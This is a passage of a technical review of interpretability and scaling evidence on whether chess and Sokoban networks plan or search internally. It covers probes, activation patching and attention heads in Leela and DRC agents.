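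More data helped at every model size. Networks with seven million parameters or more began to overfit on the smallest dataset, but not on larger datasets. Larger networks therefore need more data, and comparing network sizes on too little data would understate what the larger ones can do.

### Depth with the number of parameters fixed

In a separate experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count constant, by making the shallower networks wider. These networks were about the size of the nine-million model and learned from one million games:

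| Layers | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 62.3% |

They tried this because search repeats similar steps, and a transformer might learn to carry out successive steps in successive layers. A deeper network could then carry out a longer search. Depth mattered, but the benefit levelled off at around eight layers. A later version of the paper puts that point nearer 16 layers, so the exact number is uncertain. The test used only 1,000 puzzles, and the 0.9-point drop from eight layers to 16 could easily be due to chance.

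The improvement from two layers to eight is more informative. These networks all had about the same capacity to store patterns, and any transformer layer can connect any two squares, so the improvement must come from the extra serial steps rather than from storage or distance. The networks could have used those steps for lookahead, but they could equally have used them to work out which pieces attack and defend each other, which also takes several steps but concerns only the present position.

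The levelling-off also does not show that longer lookahead is useless. If the networks' other proportions stayed the same, the 16-layer network had to be about 30% narrower than the eight-layer one, and the lost width may have offset the gain from depth. The fixed-compute Sokoban experiments of Anokhin and colleagues had the same problem.

### A rating of 2895, or of 2299

DeepMind's largest model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans, which the company calls grandmaster level. Against bots, it reached only 2299. Part of the gap probably comes from the rating pools, since humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while many bots play on, which gives the network more chances to make mistakes.

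A third possible reason, directly related to lookahead, is that the network makes tactical mistakes that human opponents in blitz often miss. Engines reliably punish these mistakes because they search. Chess masters who analysed the games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to bots. In one example, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

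The agent also used Stockfish in some completely winning positions. Because the agent sees only the current position, it could otherwise switch between several plans without completing any. When the network and Stockfish both rated all of the network's top five moves above 99%, the agent played the one Stockfish rated highest.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for chess networks that play without search, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength. They also know of no such network that has been tested at classical time controls.

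### Leela's transformers

The policy networks of the Leela Chess Zero project (Lc0) also learn from search. For each position, they are trained to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. Unlike DeepMind's small network that only names a move, they therefore learn how the search ranked the other moves as well.

In Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), Daniel Monroe compares four generations with T78, the project's strongest convolutional network:

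| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Billion operations per position | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | – | – | 194.5 million | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | 12 | 1,024 | 92 million | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | 15 | 768 | 82 million | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | 15 | 768 | 105.5 million | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | 15 | 1,024 | 191.3 million | 7.6 | +270 |

BT2 is smaller than BT1 and uses less computation, yet it is 110 points stronger. It has three more layers, but the Lc0 project attributes the improvement to more attention heads (parallel units that determine which squares draw information from which others) and a better way of encoding position. From BT2 to BT4, strength rose by 147 points while the number of layers stayed at 15. The last step, to BT4, roughly doubled the network's size by making it wider and accounted for 91 of those points.

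Position encoding matters because closeness on a chessboard depends on how the pieces move. A bishop on a1 can attack h8 along an empty diagonal, although the two squares are as far apart as possible. Leela's networks add a bias $b_{ij}$ to the usual attention score between squares $i$ and $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from the two squares, and $d$ is their length. A simple version learns one fixed bias for each pair of squares. In Lc0's tests, this made a network play as if it were 50% larger. In the improved version, the network computes the biases from a summary of the whole position, so it can, for instance, weaken links between distant squares when pawns block the board. This added the equivalent of another 50%, so the two changes together were worth about as much as making the network 2.25 times larger.

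Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found a similar result with a different encoding, which raised move-prediction accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a basic encoding in networks of six million parameters. Doubling the model's size added about 1.5 points. Their larger network, CF-240M, with 15 layers and 243 million parameters, reached 2347 Elo by playing its most probable move, compared with 2105 for the eight-layer CF-6M. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because CF-240M was also four times as wide and trained on many more games.

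*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) returned to biases computed from the position. In networks of about four million parameters, these biases added 83 Elo points over the basic encoding. The main network, Leela-CF, has 15 layers and 191 million parameters. In a tournament with the rating of DeepMind's largest model fixed at its original 2299, Leela-CF reached 2374 with one pass per move, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best.

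Leela-CF also beat a 40-layer convolutional network of about equal size by 278 points when each played its most probable move. The convolutional network had far more layers than it needed to carry information across the board, so its reach and number of serial steps did not make up for a less suitable architecture.

### How much cheaper Leela's networks are

Monroe and Chalmers report that CF-240M played slightly better than DeepMind's largest model while using about 30 times less computation per move. Leela-CF used 56 times less. These figures assume 20 passes per move for the DeepMind model, which evaluates every legal move, and one for CF-240M and Leela-CF. Per pass, the DeepMind model uses about 21 billion operations, CF-240M 12.8 billion and Leela-CF 7.6 billion. Most of the reduction therefore comes from choosing a move in one pass, while the smaller amount of computation per pass accounts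 for a factor of about two or three.

It is still impressive that one pass can match 20, since the network has to evaluate all the moves at once. Lc0 (2024) had made a similar claim after testing its networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. It took DeepMind's scores from a chart in the original paper. BT4 solved more of the puzzles by choosing its most probable moves than the DeepMind model did by evaluating every move.

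The two are closer on the full range of puzzles, where Monroe and colleagues report 93.5% for Leela-CF with one pass and 94.2% for the DeepMind model. Lc0's test used harder puzzles from a different sample and chose moves with a special "optimistic" output of BT4. Its result is good evidence that Leela's networks are competitive on hard puzzles, but it doesn't measure any lead precisely.

### Generating future positions before moving

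All of these networks output a move or an evaluation, and nothing requires them to represent later moves or positions. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, DiffuSearch, that has to predict them. Given a position, it generates its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, up to four moves in total. These all start blank, and the model fills them in over 20 rounds, erasing its least confident predictions after each round so that it can predict them again. Each round runs the same eight layers, so choosing a move takes 160 layer applications.

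The group trained it on Stockfish's preferred continuations and compared it with a same-sized network that outputs only the next move:

| Training games | Next move only | With 100 steps of tree search | DiffuSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1075 Elo | 1186 Elo | 1728 Elo |
| 100,000 | 1467 Elo | 1469 Elo | 1995 Elo |

When trained on 10,000 games, the simple network chose Stockfish's move in 22.1% of test positions. DiffuSearch did so in 15.1% when it generated only future moves, but in 41.3% when it also generated the positions between them. Most of this gain over the simple network seems to depend on revising the present move and the future together. Richer training data doesn't explain most of it, because a standard transformer that learned to write out the same moves and positions one after another reached only 27.4%.

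DiffuSearch is the clearest example here of stronger play accompanying more serial computation and explicit predictions of the future, but the experiment was small. The networks have about seven million parameters, and the tree search was easy to beat because it had to use an evaluation network trained on very little data. DiffuSearch solved 58% of the puzzles after training on 100,000 games, well short of the 89% that DeepMind's nine-million-parameter model solved after training on 100 times as many. Ye and colleagues don't show whether the advantage would hold at that scale.

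### Where searchless play stands

Attempts to improve on Leela-CF have so far brought small gains. Miłosz's group had the released network play itself without search and trained it on the results, while penalising it for dropping moves it had originally rated highly. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, but they warn that this gain is probably inflated because they picked the best of many configurations.

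Full engines are still far stronger than searchless models. *CHSM8* reports ratings between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish for the strongest recent searchless models. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Leela with search was rated 3444 and Stockfish 3652 on an established computer chess rating list in April 2026. The two sets of ratings use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but tests of a single network with and without search also find gaps of many hundreds of points.

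### Why strength doesn't establish lookahead

Ruoss's group argue that their networks can't have memorised their moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. They conclude that the largest models contain an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The evidence doesn't establish this. As in Sokoban, a network that handles new positions can't be relying on a stored table, but it could still be relying on stored patterns. It could also approximate Stockfish's evaluations without doing anything like Stockfish's search.

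Training favours lookahead only if it gives more accurate answers or is easier to learn. In the knight sacrifice that Jenner's group analysed, for example, the training target favours the knight move whether the network works out the mate or recognises a familiar kind of sacrifice.

DeepMind's nine-million-parameter model seems to rely heavily on familiar patterns. Its rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, where the pieces start in a random arrangement on the back rank but mostly move as usual. Lookahead based only on the rules should have suffered much less. However, a network might also calculate less well when it can't recognise the features it normally uses to calculate. DeepMind didn't report this test for its larger models.

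Results on harder puzzles are ambiguous evidence of lookahead, even though these puzzles often need an exact line of play. Miłosz and colleagues found that Leela-CF solved 93.9% of puzzles overall but only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or more. A network with limited lookahead would show this decline, but so would a network that had stored many patterns and lacked the rare ones. Lichess ratings also don't directly measure how many moves ahead a puzzle requires. Longer solutions are also harder to complete because every move must be correct. A network that found each move 90% of the time would solve only 66% of four-move puzzles.

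A wrong answer doesn't show that lookahead was absent, either. When Leela-CF failed a puzzle, its second choice was the correct move 71% of the time. In some of these cases, learned preferences may have overridden a winning move that earlier layers had found.

Playing strength and tactical skill can move in opposite directions. Miłosz's group fine-tuned a copy of Leela-CF on puzzles alone, which raised its score on the hardest ones from 60.0% to 68.0% but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo points. The copy still had 15 layers, so a network of that depth can score at least eight points higher than the original did. Conversely, the small CF-6M plays about 100 Elo points better than DeepMind's nine-million-parameter model but solves only 65% of the puzzles, compared with 86% for DeepMind's model in the same results. If lookahead matters mainly in sharp tactical positions, an Elo rating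 averages its effect with that of a great deal of ordinary positional judgement.

### The gap to the same network with search

Adding a tree search to a network shows how often its own first choice falls short. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind engine, and a Leela network called T82 in three ways:

| Network | Most probable move | Evaluating every legal move | 400 steps of tree search |
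|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela T82, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela T82, puzzles | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

(They describe T82 as convolutional, but its 15 blocks and width of 768 match the transformer that Jenner's group studied, so this may be a mistake.)

Both networks become considerably stronger when each legal move is tried and the resulting position evaluated. This step should add little if a single pass already assessed the consequences of every move as well as the network can evaluate them. Deeper search adds more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that rose from 1658 Elo without search to 3251 with 100,000 search steps per move, with the last tenfold increase in search steps adding 137 points.

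Any lookahead these networks do internally is much less thorough than a real search. The gap between their strength with and without search can't show how much they do, because a network that looks three moves ahead and one that looks none ahead would both benefit from a deeper search. T82, the stronger network, gains 566 points from 400 search steps, while AlphaZero gains 693. This difference would be expected if T82 did more lookahead internally, but better stored patterns would also narrow the gap, and the two networks differ in size, architecture and training.

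## Plans found inside Sokoban networks of different depth

Researchers can't tell from playing strength how far ahead a network looks, but they have read plans directly from the activations of Sokoban networks. They found plans both in a network with a single recurrent layer run once per move and in a deep ResNet with no recurrence. Depth and recurrence seem to affect how far ahead a plan reaches and how soon it is ready more than they affect whether the network forms one.

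### Reading a plan from the activations

Like Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which way a box will next leave each square, if at all. For each square, the probe receives 192 numbers from DRC(3,3), made up of 32 outputs and 32 memory values from each of the network's three layers. They trained and tested the probe on hard levels and left out the first five moves, when the plan is still forming.

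Boxes never leave most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The group therefore used the F1 score. For each possible answer, precision $P$ is how often the probe is right when it gives that answer, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%. It also found at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

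The probe reads a map of directions, which doesn't show which box the agent will push first or how it will walk from one box to the next. Bush and colleagues tested whether their DRC(3,3) also stores an ordered list of actions. They trained probes on the network's activations across the whole board to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the probes that read directions from a single square. A map suits a convolutional network because each square's part of the route depends mostly on its neighbours.

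### Changing the plan

To test whether DRC(3,3) uses the map, Taufeeque and colleagues edited it and watched where the box went. If $h$ is the activations at the box's square and $p$ the probe's weights for a new direction, they changed the activations to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the score for the new direction to at least $\alpha$. They also set the scores of the other four answers to zero.

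The action changed to match the edit in 49.3% of about 24,000 trials. The edits seemed to work only when the new push would not obviously get the box stuck. To allow for this, the group also tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any of them worked. This more lenient test raised the success rate to 82.5%. Some edits may also have failed because each changes only one square, while the rest of the board still holds the old route.

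Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels that they designed to have a short and a long route. In 200 levels, the choice was between two routes for the agent to walk, and in another 200 between two routes for a box. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box towards the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes:

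| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The two groups trained their agents separately, so these results are good evidence that the plan affects behaviour in more than one training run. But edits to the agent's own route nearly always worked for Bush's group and worked only 7% of the time for Taufeeque's. A follow-up by Taufeeque and colleagues on the same network suggests that this is because the planned route affects the agent's next action only when it isn't pushing a box. Bush's group tested the edits on a walk towards the boxes, whereas the 7% comes from ordinary play, which includes many pushes.

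### One recurrent layer and a ResNet

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained box-direction probes on DRC(1,1) and on their feedforward ResNet:

| Network | Levels | Probe inputs per square | F1 | Action changed by edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Hard | 192 | 86.4% | 49.3% on average, 82.5% best case |
| DRC(1,1) | Medium | 64 | 72.3% | Not reported |
| ResNet, all layers | Medium | 1,024 | 84.5% | Not reported |
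| ResNet, best single layer | Medium | 64 or 128 | 63.9% | Not reported |

These scores can't be used to rank the networks, because they come from different levels and the ResNet's combined probe has more than five times as many inputs as DRC(3,3)'s. Each probe also predicts what its own agent will do. A weaker agent fails more levels, and the way it wanders after failing may be hard to predict however well the network stores its plans.

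DRC(1,1) mainly plans the near future. Its probe predicts the next few box moves well but distant ones less well than DRC(3,3)'s probe does. Its plan gets longer and more accurate during thinking steps, though its F1 in that test was only about 60%, compared with 84% for DRC(3,3).

The short plans of DRC(1,1) could result from too few serial steps or from too little space to store routes. It has 32 output channels per square, while DRC(3,3) has 96 and uses more than half of them for routes. If serial steps were the only problem, enough thinking steps should fix it, because DRC(1,1) makes as many layer applications in nine thinking steps as DRC(3,3) makes in one move. But extra thinking steps don't help DRC(1,1) solve levels with longer solutions, which suggests that it lacks space or that training never taught it to extend a long route. All of these explanations are uncertain because the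 training of DRC(1,1) was unstable.

A probe on the ResNet identified 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead, so a network can represent distant moves without recurrence. However, the ResNet has to recompute these moves each time it acts. Its plans improve from layer to layer, mostly in the early and middle layers, but not over the course of an episode.

The ResNet's combined score of 84.5% is harder to interpret than the single-layer scores. Taufeeque's group suggest that different layers may hold different parts of the plan. Alternatively, the probe may compute part of the plan itself by combining information that the network never combines. The group report no baseline that would help distinguish these explanations, such as the same probe on a network with random weights.

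They describe the ResNet's plan as causal and say this finding also holds for DRC(1,1). But for both networks they report only that the probe predicts future pushes, not that editing the plan changes those pushes. The causal evidence for plans in networks of other depths comes from Bush and colleagues, who tested such edits on three more agents.

### Edits on deeper and more repetitive agents

One of these agents was another ResNet, with 24 blocks of two convolutions each. Probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth. The network therefore seems to plan the boxes' routes first and then the agent's moves to push them along those routes. Its box plans take about 20 convolutions to develop fully, roughly twice the number of layer applications in one move of DRC(3,3).

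Editing the ResNet's activations changed its route, most reliably at the first block. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan there and refines it later. Alternatively, such an early edit may work like a change to the board. For example, if it makes a square look blocked, the later layers will plan around that square whether or not the first block held a plan. The results are good evidence that editing a ResNet's activations can steer it towards a chosen route, but weaker evidence about where it forms the plan.

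Bush's group trained the other two agents, DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), for 100 million steps each. Both represented plans, and editing those plans changed the agents' behaviour. In DRC(9,1), the boxes' routes were clearly present only in layers six to eight, and editing those routes worked best at layer six. The agent's own route appeared in the last two layers. DRC(9,1) also needed more moves to complete its plans than either DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3).

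DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick per step, planned more slowly than DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, but solved more unseen levels (94.2% versus 84.9%). Five thinking steps raised scores on medium levels by 5.3% for DRC(9,1) and 0.8% for DRC(1,9). Ticks therefore help a network form a plan quickly, but a single layer with few channels may not form a very good one.

### How a route grows square by square

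The 2025 follow-up by Taufeeque and colleagues explains why extra ticks make a plan longer. They inspected all 96 output channels of the DRC(3,3) agent from the first study and labelled 59 as path channels. Each path channel represents movement in one direction or, in some cases, a mixture of directions. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right. The plan is visible in these channels without a probe.

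The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the board switch on path channels near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Convolutions extend each segment by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The group call these convolutions plan-extension kernels. Some continue in a straight line, and others with smaller weights make a turn, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.
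3. Negative signals stop the segment at walls, at targets and next to boxes.
4. If a segment runs into a wall, the negative signal spreads back along it and weakens it, so another route can take over.
5. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The agent's path channels then copy the boxes' routes, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. Other channels extract the next action from the agent's current square and spread it over the whole grid for the output layers.

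Each layer application can extend a segment by at most one square. In a 20×20 level, Taufeeque's group saw routes extend seven to ten squares from a box and a target. They say this took four steps, which would be 36 layer applications, but the image they cite is from the fourth tick, after about 12. The speed is therefore between a quarter of a square and nearly one square per layer application. At the slower speed, DRC(3,3) would be using only a small part of its serial computation to lengthen routes.

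This mechanism may also explain why DRC(9,1) plans slowly. In DRC(3,3), all three layers hold parts of the plan and each runs three times per move, so the network can extend a route up to nine times per move. DRC(9,1) also makes nine layer applications per move, but if only three of its layers hold the boxes' routes, it can extend a route at most three times. Nobody has examined DRC(9,1)'s kernels to check this.

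Some path channels represent pushes within about the next ten steps, and others represent pushes roughly ten to 50 steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel, where it doesn't interfere with the earlier one, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. Planning for several boxes therefore requires width as well as serial steps, which is another reason to expect DRC(1,1) to have trouble with long plans.

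The path channels also help show what the network gains by carrying its state between moves. When the group cleared the carried values of all 59 path channels at every move, the share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

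The plan passes from one move to the next mostly through the ConvLSTM layers' outputs, and the agent can do without much of their separate memory. Replacing the memory's carried values with their averages reduced the solve rate by about 21%, whereas doing the same to the outputs left the agent unable to solve any levels. This fits Guez and colleagues' finding that a network with a simpler layer and no separate memory played almost as well.

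Editing the box path channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe in its best-case test. For the agent's own path channels, the figure was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The group thinks edits based on the probes were less effective because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

Four more separately trained DRC(3,3) agents also contain path channels and plan-extension kernels. The mechanism therefore seems typical of DRC(3,3), although the study didn't test for it in DRC(1,1) or the ResNet.

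### Zig-zag levels and fading routes

In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, DRC(3,3) failed on long routes however many thinking steps it had, although an agent that waits long enough should be able to plan a route of any length if each layer application can extend it. The tests used zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. DRC(3,3) solved these levels up to 15×15 squares, which have five lanes, but failed from 16×16 onwards. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route.

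The original output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the group replaced them for this test. The replacement reads the next action from each square's activations and combines the results. It matched the original layers on only 77.9% of moves in ordinary medium levels, so it could have caused some failures on larger boards.

The follow-up by Taufeeque and colleagues found a more basic problem in the plan itself, which is that a route's activations fade as it gets longer. In a 40×40 level, the network could not extend its routes beyond 10 to 15 squares. Suppose, for illustration, that each extension multiplied the signal by 0.8. Only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. If the multiplier were 20% larger, or 0.96, 54% would be left. The actual network has gates and repeated input from the board, so it doesn't follow this formula exactly, but a small change in its weights could make a similarly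 large difference.

Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of another level. With a multiplier of 1.4, a plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

The limit at 15×15 therefore comes from the learned weights, not the number of layers or ticks. The same architecture can represent longer routes, but training on 10×10 boards produced weights that were only strong enough for shorter ones.

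More thinking time helps on some large levels. DRC(3,3) solved one level from a human-made collection only after 128 thinking steps, which add 1,152 layer applications. But it solved another level when given up to 16 thinking steps and failed when given 32 or more.

### Plan or search

If DRC(3,3) searches, it must assign some kind of value to competing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values and didn't find them. Probes on the whole board could read the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly. Probes on single squares did much worse, and their outputs showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board probes mostly count the squares that the agent still plans to visit, which nearly determines the reward. The failure to find separate values is only weak evidence against search, since DRC(3,3) might evaluate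 plans in a form the probes couldn't detect.

Bush and colleagues interpret the evidence differently because they watched how plans changed. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked access to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the agent switched to a longer route. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that had an alternative. It also changed its plans when the researchers added a wall partway through an episode. They call the process evaluative and compare it to parallel bidirectional search, but they selected these examples from levels they designed. A network could also correct a bad route by following local rules, without comparing routes.

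The follow-up adds evidence for search by showing how routes compete. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also tested backtracking by turning negative signals at obstacles positive. For long-term channels, this stopped the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases, compared with 48.9% for short-term channels.

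DRC(3,3) thus generates several partial routes, rejects some that are blocked and selects among the rest. The group compare a route's strength to an estimate of how good an action is, but it doesn't track the reward the agent would get. In one experiment, they started the network with two partly built routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, although it would take more steps. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It normally picks short routes because they connect sooner, and doesn't compare how many steps they would take.

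This is enough to call it a limited form of search over routes for a single box. There is much less evidence that the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes. In one training level, Taufeeque's group found the agent repeatedly putting one box on a target, removing it and putting another there. Such failures are rare, but a comparison of complete solutions should rule them out. The group also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

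In the follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call DRC(3,3) a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The label depends on treating route strength as an objective that the network optimizes. It seems stronger than the evidence, because a network that favors whichever route connects first can play well without representing what makes a solution good.

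It is still unclear whether networks of other depths choose among routes in the same way. In the ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied, an early layer sent two boxes to the same target and later layers redirected one of them, much as the DRC does over successive ticks. But the ResNet has separate weights in every block, so to build routes by the same method it would have to learn the plan-extension step again in each block that uses it, whereas DRC(3,3) learns the step in three layers and reuses it at every tick.

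## How one 15-layer chess network spends its layers on future moves

The Leela network that Jenner's group studied must do any lookahead in a single pass through its 15 layers. Three studies of this network find that information about the player's next move affects the choice of current move mainly through layers 10 to 12, and that moves further ahead usually have weaker effects. The last layers sometimes replace a winning move with a losing one, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the network needed more layers.

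*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* numbers the layers from 0 to 14. The other two papers appear to do the same, so layer 12 is the thirteenth of the 15.

### How the test puzzles were chosen

Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. The second move is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

Jenner and colleagues filtered the puzzles with a weaker convolutional network that had only 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if this small network gave any of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move is unpredictable if the opponent has several good replies. Cruz and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* both report following this selection but give the small network's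 thresholds as 5% and 70%. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the later paper has 23,601 puzzles, close to the original 22,500.

The selection strongly favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent takes the piece that just moved there. Jenner's group found weaker effects in the other 17% of the selected puzzles. Their results therefore describe hard tactical positions that Leela solves, most of them involving a sacrifice, and may not apply to ordinary positions.

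### Future moves on the squares where they land

Leela's output layers score each move from the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store future moves in a similar way. To test this, they patched the activations at one square in one layer and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

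Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the highest of 61 values.

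The knight sacrifice on g6, which prepares a rook mate on h4, shows how the important information moves across the board. The corrupted board differs from the original at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the mate. Patching has the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The average over all puzzles follows the same order: the corrupted square, the target of the later move, then the target of the first move.

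Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner's group suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much. Another possibility is that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### The attention head L12H12

Leela has 24 attention heads per layer, or 360 in total, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

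In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest attention weight moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this link would carry information about the rook from h4 to g6, where the network needs it to score the knight move. The group describes this as moving information backward in time.

They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the weight matters in some positions, but in most puzzles removing it had a smaller effect. The network must have other ways to pass on the information, or other reasons to prefer the correct move.

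L12H12's position in the network also fits the patching results. The third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square becomes more important than the third's after layer 12.

Other heads seem to work out the consequences of the third move. Jenner's group found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, except back to the square it came from. They tested only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same at a random square, or in the heads for other pieces, had little effect.

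This suggests that the network does more than store the third move. But the intervention affected all 15 layers at once, so it doesn't show which layers compute the move's consequences, or how many it takes.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. Its design copies the way an attention head compares two squares. If $h_y$ is the activations at square $y$ and $t_1$ is the first move's landing square, the probe scores each square as

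$$s_y = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1})$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the prediction.

The probe's accuracy in predicting the landing square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy must come from what the trained network has learned. A separate probe predicts which square the piece comes from.

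The selection of puzzles makes such high accuracy possible. Leela solves every puzzle in the set and the replies are nearly forced, so there is usually only one sensible third move to predict. In positions with several good replies, a probe would predict the third move less accurately, even if the network looked ahead perfectly.

### The preferred move after each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out the network's preferred move after every layer. To do this, it sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps their normalisation steps and passes the result to the usual output layers.

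The table shows the knight sacrifice layer by layer. The last column gives each readout's playing strength in a tournament, on the scale DeepMind used for its chess networks.

| Readout after | Knight to g6 | Strongest alternative | Elo of readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 9.8% | Knight to e6, 19.2% | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 0.5% | Queen to g8, 40.0% | 609 |
| Layer 4 | 0.1% | Rook to c4, 69.4% | 908 |
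| Layer 8 | 10.8% | Rook to c4, 14.9% | 1030 |
| Layer 9 | 14.7% | Queen to e6, 13.5% | 1055 |
| Layer 10 | 16.2% | Queen to e6, 13.5% | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 35.3% | Knight to e6, 10.5% | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 53.1% | Queen to d3, 9.8% | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 33.2% | Pawn to h4, 17.7% | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 70.7% | Pawn to a4, 5.8% | 2268 |

At the first layer, the most probable move is a queen check. From layer 4 to layer 8, it is a rook move that attacks the black queen. The knight sacrifice becomes the most probable move by a narrow margin after layer 9, and its probability more than doubles in layer 11. Head L12H12 can't have caused either change because it acts only in layer 12, where the sacrifice's probability rises by another 18 percentage points. Heads in earlier layers may carry information about the mate, or the network may partly recognise the sacrifice from the current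 position.

Across whole games, the readouts gain only 124 Elo points between layers 5 and 11, then 1,151 in the last three layers. Their ranking of the legal moves also has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. The late jump partly coincides with L12H12, but lookahead may not be the main cause. Training never required the middle layers to produce a move, so some of what they compute may be in a form that the output layers can't yet use.

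### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz extended the tests to the player's later moves in the same line. He used the original puzzles for the fifth move and a new set of about 2,200 for the seventh. He shows most of the effects as curves, so the table describes them in words where the paper gives no figure:

| Move in the line | Effect of patching its landing square | Probe for its landing square |
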